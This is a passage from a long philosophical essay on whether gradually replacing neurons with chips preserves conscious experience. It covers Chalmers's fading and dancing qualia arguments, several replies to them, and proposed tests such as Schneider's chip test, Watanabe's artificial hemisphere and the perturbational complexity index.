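Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, hearing fans shout and feeling a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip. Sensors convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, the chip works out how the neuron would have responded, and the device sends neighbouring cells the signals the neuron would have sent. Once the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so biochemistry is needed only at the edge of the growing patch. The surgeon continues until no living neurons are left, and Chalmers calls the result Robot.

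His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot has no experience, because chips are the wrong material.
2. A series of small steps leads from the living brain to Robot, each replacing one neuron with a functional equivalent.
3. No step changes the functional organisation, so the person says, does and judges the same things throughout.
4. If Robot has no experience, then experience must either vanish suddenly at some step or fade over many steps.
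5. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly.
6. It is very unlikely to fade without the person noticing.
7. The supposition in step 1 is therefore probably false, and experience persists to the end.

#### Why experience should not vanish suddenly

Each step changes only a tiny fraction of the brain. If one step removed all experience, the surgeon could turn a person's experience on and off by swapping a single neuron and its chip. The surgeon could also divide that step into smaller ones, until replacing a few molecules was enough to remove all experience. Chalmers argues that this would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, and that it would be arbitrary to place it at any particular point, such as when 25% or 50% of the neurons have been replaced.

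Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez replied in 2024 that small changes can have sudden effects without any break in the laws. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes their example. The vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. When L is 0, vividness can stay steady at 1. As L falls to −0.25, the steady level drops to about 0.71. Below that, the only steady level is zero, so a tiny further loss of neurons makes experience collapse.

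Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows such an equation. He adds that H still falls through every value between 0.71 and zero, and that the equation alone does not determine whether this takes a moment or a year. If it takes long enough, the person would have a period of faded experience without noticing it.

#### Why experience should not fade unnoticed

Chalmers calls the person halfway through the series Joe. If experience fades, Joe may see a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd, and feel only a twinge instead of a headache. But he has the same functional organisation as Chalmers, so he still exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He also judges that his experience is vivid, at least if judging consists in the right kind of processing.

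Joe would then be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, although he was awake, attentive and reasoning normally. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because conscious people can usually judge what they are experiencing unless something has gone wrong with their thinking. Experience does fade when someone falls asleep, but their abilities and judgements change too, whereas Joe can still distinguish every shade of red on the court.

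Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, someone who has lost their sight through brain damage insists that they can see. Chalmers answers that these people's reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not. Block objected in 2023 that Joe's introspection, his ability to tell what he is experiencing, has also gone wrong. He added that Chalmers cannot assume Joe is healthy just because his functional organisation is normal. The dispute is about whether functional organisation is all that matters.

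Chalmers accepts that unnoticed fading involves no contradiction, and argues only that it is much less plausible than the alternative. But the alternative is also hard to accept, because the argument is not limited to silicon. Tiny people with radios could take over from the neurons, and then a single clerk could do all their jobs by keeping written records of every neuron's state. Chalmers concludes that the system would have the same experiences if the marks on paper preserved the causal organisation. He admits that this sounds strange, but replies that it is just as strange for a mass of neurons to produce experience.

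### Moravec, Searle and the mute patient

Zenon Pylyshyn used a replacement story in 1980, before Chalmers did, to mock Searle's view that thought depends on the causal powers of the brain. In Pylyshyn's version, a person whose neurons are replaced with chips keeps speaking as before but gradually stops meaning anything by the words.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar operation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon simulates a thin layer of brain tissue while the patient is awake, and the patient can press a button to let the simulation briefly take over from that layer. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. According to *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018), Moravec thought that conscious experience would not change, while Searle thought that it would gradually vanish.

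In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined the replacement from the patient's side, with experience shrinking to nothing while outward behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

Joe is mistaken, but Searle's patient knows what is happening and cannot say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this knowledge or to the new feeling of horror. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have before the operation, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. Searle's version therefore works only if beliefs can change while the brain stays functionally the same. Many people who accept that chips cannot feel would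 reject this much stronger claim.

### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experience, it might be of a different kind. Özkural thinks a simulated brain would probably feel something, but with a different "texture", and would still claim nothing had changed. The fading argument cannot rule this out. If Robot saw blue where Chalmers saw red, the people in between might see intermediate colours, with every contrast between colours intact. None of them would need to be wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was.

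Chalmers therefore gives a separate argument. Suppose a living brain sees red and its chip copy sees blue, and the replacement happens in ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the colour enough for a person to notice under normal conditions. Chalmers then imagines installing the chips for that stage as a backup circuit in the living brain, with a switch that determines whether the tissue or the backup controls the neighbouring cells.

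Flipping the switch should change the person's experience from red to blue, or at least by a noticeable amount, and flipping it back should restore the red. But the backup sends exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, so the rest of the brain works as it would have anyway. The person could stare at an apple while its colour switched back and forth in their experience and never notice. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's condition, because the change is large and sudden and happens while the person is paying full attention.

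If such unnoticed changes were possible, he adds, they might already be happening to everyone. The molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. We normally assume that we would notice if our experience of colour changed, but a defender of dancing qualia has to give up that assumption.

The argument does not rule out very small changes in experience. A shift between two very similar shades could go unnoticed in an ordinary brain, so it would be unsurprising if one also went unnoticed as neurons were replaced. The argument also does not directly rule out an effect of speed, because chips that run much faster or slower than neurons could not simply take over from them. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed changed the colours a person experiences when nothing else did.

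He originally considered this argument the stronger of the two, but Mogensen reports that he has since changed his mind. The argument is most convincing when the person stays conscious throughout the switch. If the switch turned all experience off and on again, the person might not notice, because nobody would be there to register the gap. Some researchers think ordinary experience already consists of separate frames with unnoticed gaps between them.

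Chalmers also says that building the switch would be pointless, because the person would certainly report a constant red. That report would be poor evidence, because the set-up guarantees it whether or not the colour changes.

### Whether Joe's judgement counts as evidence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this problem undermines both arguments. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) starts with the people Chalmers needs to persuade, who suspect that a brain made of chips might feel nothing even though it insists that it is conscious. If they trusted what Robot says, they would not need the argument. But if they distrust Robot, they have no clear reason to trust Joe, who has many of the same chips and gives the same answers.

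Schwitzgebel's 2024 post with the same title describes the situation as symmetrical. We trust the judgements of the person at the start of the series, and the doubter distrusts those of Robot at the end. We could extend the trust forwards or the distrust backwards, and the story gives us no basis for deciding where to stop.

He also explains how Joe could be mistaken without any strange malfunction. Suppose, as a simplification, that a living part of the brain detects what the person is experiencing by sending queries to other parts, such as a query to the visual cortex about whether an experience of red is taking place. If surgeons have replaced the visual cortex with chips that give exactly the same answers, the reply will be yes even if the experience has gone. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. Even someone with excellent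 eyesight would, unsurprisingly, call the tree green.

Some philosophers hold that genuine introspection cannot be wrong, perhaps because a judgement about an experience contains the experience itself. Schwitzgebel replies that this would not remove the doubt, because the doubter would then ask whether Joe is introspecting or only going through a process that produces the same words.

Chalmers has a good answer to part of this. He relies on the general rule that a conscious, rational being can judge its own experience, not on Joe's testimony. If Robot is not conscious, as the doubter believes, then it is no exception to that rule. Chalmers writes that in Robot's case, "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". Joe is conscious, though only faintly, so the rule applies to him. The doubter can therefore consistently distrust Robot and still find Joe's error surprising.

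But the rule comes from people with ordinary brains, where the signals that normally accompany the experience of red come from living visual cortex. Nobody has observed what happens when something else produces the same signals. If experience depends on the tissue, we should expect Joe to make this error. So I think Schwitzgebel's objection shows that the argument shouldn't persuade someone who starts out neutral, though it gives no reason to think that Joe's experience would fade. Schwitzgebel shares Chalmers's conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the universe probably contains many intelligent species with very different bodies, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few with the right material for experience.

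The same problem affects Moravec's button. A patient who says the simulation feels the same may be right, but a good simulation would make them say so even if they were wrong.

### Mogensen's reply from vagueness

Under Schwitzgebel's objection, Joe can be wrong about his experience. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, tries to show that someone who thinks experience requires living tissue need not accept that Joe is wrong. He relies on the fact that many words have no exact boundary. There may be no particular number of living neurons at which a system stops being a brain, just as there is no particular number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

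His reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Suppose that each experience is a particular pattern of activity across a brain, in the way that water is H₂O. The vivid experience of the basketball game is one such pattern.
2. Replacing neurons does not turn this pattern into the pattern for a dimmer experience. The overall pattern stays the same, and only the material changes.
3. "Brain activity" is vague. Somewhere in the series, it becomes indeterminate whether the mixture of cells and chips still counts as a brain.
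4. At that point, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience.
5. Joe is therefore never definitely conscious and wrong about what he feels, and there is no particular step at which he definitely loses his experience.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, bit by bit. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else.

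Some theories of vagueness allow a sentence to be partly true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reasonable person could require anything from 40% to 60% of the neurons to be alive before calling the system a brain, and that all these cut-offs are equally acceptable. The degree to which "the system is a brain" is true is then the share of these cut-offs that the system meets.

| Living neurons | Degree of truth of "Joe has the vivid experience" | Status |
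|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | Definitely true |
| 55% | 0.75 | Indeterminate |
| 45% | 0.25 | Indeterminate |
| 30% | 0 | Definitely false |

What declines gradually is the truth of the claim that Joe is having the experience. The colours he sees do not fade.

Other philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. In that case, a single replacement would end Joe's vivid experience. Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright socks until there is no longer a sentence on the page. An experience might likewise keep representing bright colours until the brain activity that carries it is too degraded to carry anything.

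#### Replacing the visual cortex first

Surgeons could replace neurons in any order, which creates a difficulty for Mogensen. If they replaced all the neurons that process vision and no others, one might expect Joe to lose only his visual experience. He would then be definitely conscious but mistaken in thinking he could still see the game.

Mogensen avoids this result by assuming that experience is holistic, meaning that activity in the hearing or pain areas produces experience only as part of a larger pattern that joins the different areas. Joe's visual chips still contribute to this pattern, so it remains the pattern for the whole scene. If the pattern counts as brain activity, Joe has the entire original experience, including sight; otherwise, he has none of it. Someone who goes blind after damage to the visual cortex differs from Joe because their pattern lacks the visual information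 itself.

On Mogensen's assumptions, the proportion of living tissue in the whole pattern matters more than which piece surgeons replace. If surgeons replaced only a small patch of visual cortex, the whole would presumably still count as a brain, and the person would keep all of their visual experience even though the chips could produce none by themselves. On most other theories that require living tissue, one would expect the person to lose whatever the patch had contributed.

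Holism is controversial, but Mogensen points out that Chalmers accepts it, with some caveats. Holism would also explain why the sights, sounds and pains a person has at one moment seem to belong to a single experience. Lamme's recurrent processing theory supports the opposite view, since it ties visual experience to local loops. But the theory allows experiences that people cannot report, which weakens Chalmers's premise that a healthy person can judge what they are experiencing. Someone who rejects holism because of Lamme's theory will therefore find it harder to use the fading argument.

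#### The cost of borderline experience

Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think there can be no borderline cases of experience. A faint pain is still definitely a pain, and it is hard to imagine a state that is neither felt nor unfelt. This is probably the strongest objection to Mogensen's reply.

Mogensen answers that conscious animals evolved from single cells by small changes. If consciousness has no borderline cases, one of those changes must have produced the first experience, unless all living things are conscious or none are. He also argues that ruling out borderline cases comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false, because every kind of brain activity has vague boundaries. Joe may still insist that he is definitely conscious when he is only a borderline case, but everything we know about how well people judge their own experience comes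 from people who are definitely conscious.

The reply works if one accepts both vagueness and holism, each of which a supporter of a biological theory can reasonably believe. Mogensen shows that such supporters can reject the fading argument without saying that a healthy, conscious person could be completely wrong about what they feel. He does not argue that a biological theory is true.

### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

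The argument assumes that a chip could be functionally equivalent to a neuron. Besides firing, neurons release the drifting chemicals that Seth mentions and respond to hormones, gases and changes in temperature. The chip would need to reproduce all of this wherever it affects the rest of the brain. It would also have to change with experience as the neuron would have. Small errors could add up over billions of replacements.

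In a note to a 2024 working paper with the same title as his article, Mogensen refers to the philosopher Rosa Cao, who has described how hard it would be to get neurons and silicon parts to interact without altering the organisation. Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have also argued, more generally, that the laws of nature may allow only something very like brain tissue to do what brain tissue does.

Chalmers replies that a practical obstacle, such as a lack of space for the chip, does not affect the principle. If no chip could copy a neuron even in principle, his claim would still be true, because it only describes what would happen if two systems had the same organisation. Instead of replacing one neuron at a time, surgeons could also replace parts of a cell, or a larger region at once, as long as the organisation that determines behaviour stayed the same.

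This rescues the principle but makes it less useful. If Cao and Godfrey-Smith are right, it may not apply to any silicon device. A chip that copied a neuron's electrical pulses but not its slower chemistry would not be equivalent to the neuron, so the argument would not show that a brain made of such chips felt anything. Searle mentioned the possibility that replacement would slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers correctly answers that this outcome, though very serious for the patient, is irrelevant to his principle.

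### Shanahan's case against integrated information theory

Integrated information theory implies that a conventional computer has almost no experience, because its wiring gives it a low Φ. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* uses gradual replacement to show what defenders of the theory must therefore accept.

He changes the operation so that it replaces the brain's wiring as well as its neurons. Tiny devices pass the signals of each replaced neuron to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back the result. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, their connection is simulated too. By the end, the brain has lost its physical feedback loops, and with them nearly all of its Φ, but the person's behaviour hasn't changed.

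In Shanahan's version, the patient is Tononi, who does not know about the operation. Afterwards, this "Twin Tononi" defends integrated information theory and is certain that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan showing that a simulation is producing everything he says. He can refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up the claim that a simulation cannot be conscious. Shanahan thinks he would give up the claim. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin was wrong, and was a zombie who sincerely claimed an experience he did not have.

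Next in the story, someone tortures the twin and then switches Tononi's biological neurons back on, updated with everything that has happened. According to the theory, nobody felt any pain, but Tononi would remember the torture as if it had been real. Shanahan imagines offering him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before the switch back. A firm believer in the theory should gladly accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

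But they might refuse because they are not certain of the theory, which would not show that it was false. Someone who was 95% sure of it would still be accepting a 5% chance of real torture, which is a good reason to turn down $10,000.

The point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Tononi and his twin both say they are certain they are conscious, and functionally equivalent chains of events lead them to say so. Neither has measured his own Φ. If the twin's certainty is worthless, it is unclear why Tononi's is any better. A defender can reply that Tononi's certainty comes from having the experience, not from whatever makes him talk about it. But then the experience seems to make no difference to what he says, since the twin says the same things without it. Shanahan admits that functionalists have a similar problem, because people have no direct access to their brain's functional organisation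 either.

Defenders of the theory must therefore accept that a person could lose most of their experience while sincerely denying any loss. They may also accept some sudden changes, like the one the theory predicts as the corpus callosum weakens. Findlay and colleagues already hold that functionally equivalent systems can differ in experience, so for them the replacement story describes a consequence of the theory and does not refute it.

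### Why the argument does not reach an added AI module

All these arguments concern a device that takes over from brain tissue and copies its organisation. The memory module from the previous section copies nothing, and no series of small, organisation-preserving steps turns a piece of the woman's brain into it. Chalmers writes that the principle "does not even come into play" where a system does not duplicate the original organisation.

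Even if every premise is true, the replacement argument gives no support to the idea that the module is conscious. It also doesn't show that the module is unconscious, since the module might be conscious for some other reason. The same applies to Kurzweil's synthetic neocortex, because its levels would be new. The argument also wouldn't cover Novella's third hemisphere unless engineers built it as an exact copy of an existing one.

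An exact copy of a brain part can also be unconscious because of the role that part plays. If people do not experience the work of the cerebellum, chips that replace its neurons one by one should be just as unconscious, because the principle implies that the replacement leaves experience unchanged, not that every part produces experience.

Engineers would also have little reason to stop at exact copies. The advantages Kurzweil hopes for all require digital components to work differently from the tissue they replace. If a patient received a perfect digital visual cortex and later installed an upgrade that recognised faces in the dark, the argument would apply to the original device but not the upgraded one.

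## Tests proposed for experience in an artificial part of the brain

Chalmers thought building his switch between living tissue and a chip would be pointless, because the patient would be certain to report no change. Other researchers have proposed tests with devices that would not copy the brain exactly, so a person might notice that something was missing. It is hard to know whether the person's answer would be evidence about experience or only about the signals the device sends to the rest of the brain.

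### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed the chip test in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. She worries that silicon may be the wrong material for experience. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal to life, she argues, so they might also matter to consciousness, even if chips process information better than neurons do. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe a procedure with four steps:

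1. Surgeons connect a chip that can do the work of a small brain region involved in some kind of experience.
2. They temporarily suppress the region's own activity, for example with a magnetic field, so that the chip takes over.
3. The person attends to their experience and reports whether anything is missing.
4. If something is missing, the surgeons stop. If not, they go on to the next region.

Each replaced region has to be smaller than the area that any theory treats as crucial for consciousness. Schneider expects that losses would then appear gradually, while the person could still notice them. If surgeons replaced the whole brain and the person reported no loss, she would conclude that chips of that kind can support experience.

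A failed test shows much less, because the wiring may be faulty or the chip badly designed. Only a long record of failures would count against silicon itself. Schneider also makes an exception for "sham" chips, deliberately designed to send false signals about experience. She thinks these would be hard to build and are unlikely to appear.

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that an honest engineer could produce the same problem. A well-made replacement for a region that supports thirst would send the signals that lead the person to judge they are thirsty, whether or not they still felt thirst.

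| The chip | Experience | What the person says |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the right signals and supports experience | Remains | Nothing is missing |
| Sends the right signals but cannot support experience | Lost | Nothing is missing |
| Sends the wrong signals and disrupts experience | Reduced | Something is missing |
| Supports experience but sends too little to the areas that judge it | Remains | Something is missing |

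The answers in the last column depend on the signals, not on the experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an audience problem, because the sceptics who would want the test have no reason to trust its result. Schwitzgebel later made the same objection to Chalmers. It is more serious for the chip test, which relies entirely on testimony, than for Chalmers, who did not rely on anyone's testimony.

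The test may still give some evidence that the new brain keeps the original exchanges between regions. If surgeons replaced a whole brain at once, the new one might behave correctly but work quite differently inside, perhaps by passing signals almost entirely forward. In a gradual replacement, each chip has to work with the tissue around it, so the original exchanges are more likely to survive. Udell and Schwitzgebel think this evidence could interest someone who believes that experience depends on organisation at that scale. The test would not show how each chip works internally.

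### Questioning the component itself

The chip test would miss a component with a separate consciousness, because the person would not share its experience. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed another test, for AI systems that can hold a conversation. Researchers could in principle use it on a component before connecting it to a brain.

Schneider and Turner would keep the system off the internet and away from information about consciousness, then ask it questions such as whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. They reason that if it discussed such matters fluently, the best explanation would be that it was drawing on its own experience. The system would need to understand the word "survive" without knowing enough to imitate human answers, which rules out any program trained on a large sample of ordinary human writing.

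Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt that even a well-isolated system would convince a sceptic. The program might simply associate deletion with death and death with sadness, and answer that deletion would be sad. The test also can't assess a memory module that can only return the names of restaurants.

### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, thinks that no outside measurement can show whether a machine is conscious. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), Watanabe proposes connecting the machine to one's own brain and "seeing for ourselves".

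Each hemisphere of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field. In Watanabe's test, surgeons would replace one hemisphere, say the right, with an artificial one that received the left half of the view. The person would then judge whether they saw both halves as a single scene. If they did, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere was conscious and that its experience had joined that of the living one, according to the abstract in OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020).

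The device would be a simulated network of neurons. In Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, engineers would take the network's initial wiring from electron microscope images of thin slices of a dead person's brain, then train it on a lifetime's worth of video.

#### Why the link has to resemble the natural one

If a camera stimulated someone's living visual cortex and they saw a flash of light, this would not show that the camera was conscious, because the living cortex could produce the whole experience. To avoid this problem, Watanabe would connect his device only through the fibres that normally join the hemispheres: the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles, the anterior and posterior commissures. On its page, his laboratory at the University of Tokyo proposes cutting these fibres and inserting a thin chip with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would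 encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the chip.

In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, Watanabe (2014) assumes that these fibres do not carry a full copy of what each hemisphere sees. Many neurons in the later visual areas respond to a face in much the same way whatever its position or size, so their signals leave out a lot of detail. If the artificial link carried only signals like these, and the person still saw the left half of the scene in fine detail, the living hemisphere could not have built that detail from what it received. Watanabe infers that the device must have produced the experience.

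He also makes a bolder prediction that, if the device is conscious, there should be two objects the person can tell apart by how they look, even though the signals crossing the link are the same for both.

#### Whether the living half could report what an unconscious half detects

The prediction runs into trouble as soon as the person answers a question. Let X be the object shown to the device, Z everything that crosses the link, and Y the person's answer. If the living hemisphere produces the answer and learns about the object only through the link, then

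I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z),

where I is the information that one quantity gives about another. Suppose the two objects appear equally often and the person identifies each correctly 90% of the time. Their answers then carry about 0.53 bits per trial about which object it was, so at least 0.53 bits must have crossed the link. If nothing about the difference had crossed, they would be right only half the time.

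Watanabe accepts that his prediction seems to break the laws of physics, but thinks something similar happens in ordinary brains. He suggests that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations in neural activity that spread across both hemispheres and could not be decoded by anyone. But if the fluctuations reliably changed the person's answers, they would carry information in the sense used above, even if no researcher could decode it.

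The living hemisphere could therefore report what the device had detected without the device being conscious. The device might send something like a description, and the person would know there was a red cup on the left without seeing it. Watanabe's test rules out this case because it requires actual seeing. It is harder to rule out that the living hemisphere turns sparse signals into a visual experience of its own. Each eye has a blind spot with no light receptors, yet people who close the other eye do not see a hole there because the brain fills it in. Filling in has limits, since damage to the visual cortex on one side usually causes blindness in half the visual field. But people with such damage do not receive the signals that Watanabe's device would send.

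The test also assumes that each hemisphere produces its own share of visual experience, which Watanabe calls a "master-master" arrangement. He bases this on Sperry's split-brain patients, but Pinto and colleagues' *Split brain* (2017) reported that such patients have divided perception but a single consciousness. If one living hemisphere can support experience of the whole scene, seeing the whole scene would not show that the device contributed any of that experience.

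#### What a failure or an animal experiment would show

If the person saw only half the scene, the device might be unconscious, the fibres might have failed to regrow, or the training might have been inadequate. A better experiment would change the device's inner workings while keeping the signals across the link the same. But the living hemisphere would then receive exactly what it had before, so the person would give the same answers.

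Watanabe has suggested a simpler version for animals with two living hemispheres. Researchers would cut the natural link and install an artificial one that could filter out the chaotic fluctuations. If an animal could match objects on its left and right with the filter off but not with it on, he would count this as strong evidence for his theory. That result would show that the fluctuations help the animal do the task, but not that they are the animal's experience.

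All of this remains theoretical. In 2022 Watanabe told Research Features that the hardware might be ready in a decade or so, and that adjusting the simulated network until it behaved like a mammal's brain would be harder. Two of the 2025 conference papers listed on his project's site at the University of Tokyo model the visual system of a fruit fly.

### The perturbational complexity index

Some measures of consciousness do not require the person to say anything at the time. The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, is the best known. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced it in 2013 to assess patients who cannot respond. Researchers do the following:

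1. They apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex many times and record the electrical response on the scalp.
2. They average the recordings, which removes most of the activity unrelated to the pulse.
3. They make a table of places in the cortex and moments in time, with a 1 wherever the response is clearly above the usual level and a 0 elsewhere.
4. They measure how far a computer can compress the table.

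A response that stays in one place, or that spreads everywhere in the same form, compresses well. A response that spreads widely and differs from area to area does not. The index is

PCI = c log₂L / (L H),

where L is the number of entries in the table and c is the number of distinct patterns the compression program finds. H corrects for the balance of ones and zeros. If p is the share of ones,

H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

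The index usually lies between 0 and 1. In the 2013 study, people who were awake scored between 0.44 and 0.67, while people in deep sleep or under certain anaesthetics scored between 0.12 and 0.31. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.31 correctly classified all 150 people in a comparison group, who could describe their experience at the time or afterwards. Thirty-six of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state scored above the threshold, as did nine of 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them.

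#### Why the threshold may not carry over to chips

A high PCI in someone with an implant would suggest that the person was conscious, but not that the implant contributed to their consciousness. The score describes the whole brain's response, and the living tissue might account for all of it.

Researchers could instead test the implant alone. A magnetic pulse would be of little use, so they would have to change some of the chip's internal values and record what followed. The score would depend on which values they chose. In a chip that simulates cortex, the simulated neurons might respond exactly as living ones would and score highly, while the voltages in the circuits formed a quite different pattern. Functionalists would care about the simulated neurons and supporters of integrated information theory about the circuits, so the index could not settle their disagreement.

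Complexity is also easy to produce in a computer. Programs that check whether a file has been altered often use a hash function, which turns the file into a short string of bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the string, in an irregular pattern that is the same every time. Applying the PCI formula to a long table of such changes would give a value close to 1, higher than for any waking human. Almost nobody thinks a hash function feels anything, so complexity may be a good sign of consciousness in a human brain only because the brain already has whatever else consciousness requires.

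*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) recommends testing a theory in humans first, then extending it to machines with as much confidence as the human results justify. This is sensible, but human tests cannot easily separate the possible causes of experience. Deep sleep, for example, changes a person's experience, their information processing and the physical interactions in their brain all at once. According to a paper summarised by Neuroscience News, masking and similar methods have a related problem, because they alter the brain's general ability to process a picture as well as the experience of it.

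### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued in 2019 that no experiment could support integrated information theory's claim that a network without physical feedback is unconscious. For any network with feedback, a network without it can give the same outputs for a limited time.

Suppose that a network's state at each step depends on its previous state and its latest input:

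s₁ = f(s₀, x₀), s₂ = f(s₁, x₁), s₃ = f(s₂, x₂), and so on.

Engineers could "unfold" the network by building a separate layer for every step. The first layer would calculate s₁ and pass it to the second, which would calculate s₂. Signals would never return to an earlier layer. Unfolding 1,000 units over 100 steps would take 100,000 units in 100 layers.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Scientists learn about experience from reports, or from measures they have checked against reports.
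2. The original network and the unfolded one give the same reports.
3. The theory implies that only the original is conscious.
4. No report could therefore show that the theory is right about the difference between them.

If scientists accept the reports of both networks, the theory is false. If they reject those of the unfolded network, they are relying on the theory they set out to test. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed in 2021 that the same problem arises for any other theory whose predictions about experience can change while the reports stay the same.

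The unfolding argument concerns what evidence could show in principle, although nobody could unfold a human brain in practice. At one step per millisecond, unfolding 86 billion neurons would require about 7 × 10¹⁸ units to cover a single day. A digital substitute for cortex on a conventional chip raises the same problem about evidence with far fewer parts.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied that consciousness science should not study a brain only through its inputs and outputs, because researchers can also look inside it and know their own experience directly. A theory that explained many details of human experience would deserve some trust when applied to other systems. The reply is fair, but it works only if the physical structure explains those details better than the processing does, and in living humans the two nearly always change together.

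### Two ways biology could matter

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) applies similar reasoning to biological naturalism, which it divides into two types.

Type A is the view that machines could in principle process information exactly as a brain does, but that only the biological version would be conscious. Klatzmann and Doerig compare two devices that each give an output only when both inputs are on. One uses electrical circuits and the other uses water pipes. They do the same processing in different materials, and under Type A, consciousness depends on the material.

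Suppose surgeons replace a part of the brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that does equivalent processing. The patient behaves as before in every experiment and still claims to be conscious. If Type A is true, the patient's experience may have changed or disappeared, but no experiment could detect the difference. Klatzmann and Doerig note that the same doubt already applies to blind people who report seeing something through a brain implant.

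Under Type B, experience depends on a kind of information processing that biology makes possible and machines cannot reproduce. Experiments can test this claim. Its supporters have to name a biological feature and show both that machines cannot reproduce what it does and that experience changes with it. Klatzmann and Doerig think current proposals show at most one of these two things. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way a neuron's branches combine their signals, but nobody has shown that a chip could not do the same.

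Continuous change in the brain is another candidate. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a simulation of a chaotic system soon departs from the original. Weather models have this problem but still reproduce the typical size, speed and formation of hurricanes. A digital piece of cortex might likewise differ from the tissue in its exact activity and still do whatever matters for experience. A supporter of Type B would need to say which aspect of the continuous activity matters, and predict what people would stop experiencing without it.

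Seth's argument about living cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, could be either type. It is a Type B claim if the rebuilding gives an organism abilities that affect its conscious processing, and a Type A claim if the rebuilding would matter even without any observable effect.

Type B is compatible with functionalism, because the computations that produce experience might be ones that only living things can perform. But if a chip processed information differently from the tissue and still led to the same reports, researchers would again have to decide whether to believe them. Experiments can therefore support Type B only where the change in processing also affects something people can report.

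#### An untestable claim may still be true

Klatzmann and Doerig call Type A "scientifically inert", but they grant that it could be true. Astronomers have good reason to think there are galaxies too far away for their light ever to reach us, because well-tested theories imply it. A theory of consciousness might one day give similar support to a claim about chips, but no theory has yet done well enough in the cases researchers can test.

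The limit also applies to functionalists, because the patient's reports cannot show that the experience has survived either. Functionalists can say they treat the patient as everyone treats other people, whose experience nobody can observe directly. That is a reasonable starting point, but it is an assumption, not a result of the experiment.

### Deciding whether to accept an implant

For someone considering a replacement, a reversible trial like the chip test would still be worth having. It could reveal a badly designed chip, though not a well-designed one made of the wrong material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person starts with the chances in the second column:

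| Possibility | Before the trial | Chance of reporting no loss | After reporting no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip works badly and reduces experience | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| The chip works well but cannot support experience | 30% | 100% | 37% |
| The chip works well and experience remains | 50% | 100% | 62% |

The overall risk of losing experience falls from 50% to about 38%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the material. Repeating the trial would barely change the 38%, because the person would report no loss every time.

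How much that risk should matter depends on what the implant replaces. A person whose visual cortex no longer works has little visual experience to lose, so even a small chance of regaining some might justify the operation. If surgeons have to remove a tumour and the tissue around it, the patient loses that tissue whether or not a chip replaces it. But a healthy person who gave up working cortex for a faster implant would risk a permanent loss of experience that neither they nor their doctors could ever detect.

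## What people with brain implants do and report

People have brain implants today because they are paralysed or blind, or have a condition such as epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to replace healthy cortex with a faster chip. But these patients can describe what it is like when a computer does part of the brain's work. What their reports imply about a brain with a larger digital share depends on which part the computer does and where its results enter the brain.

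### The hippocampal prosthesis

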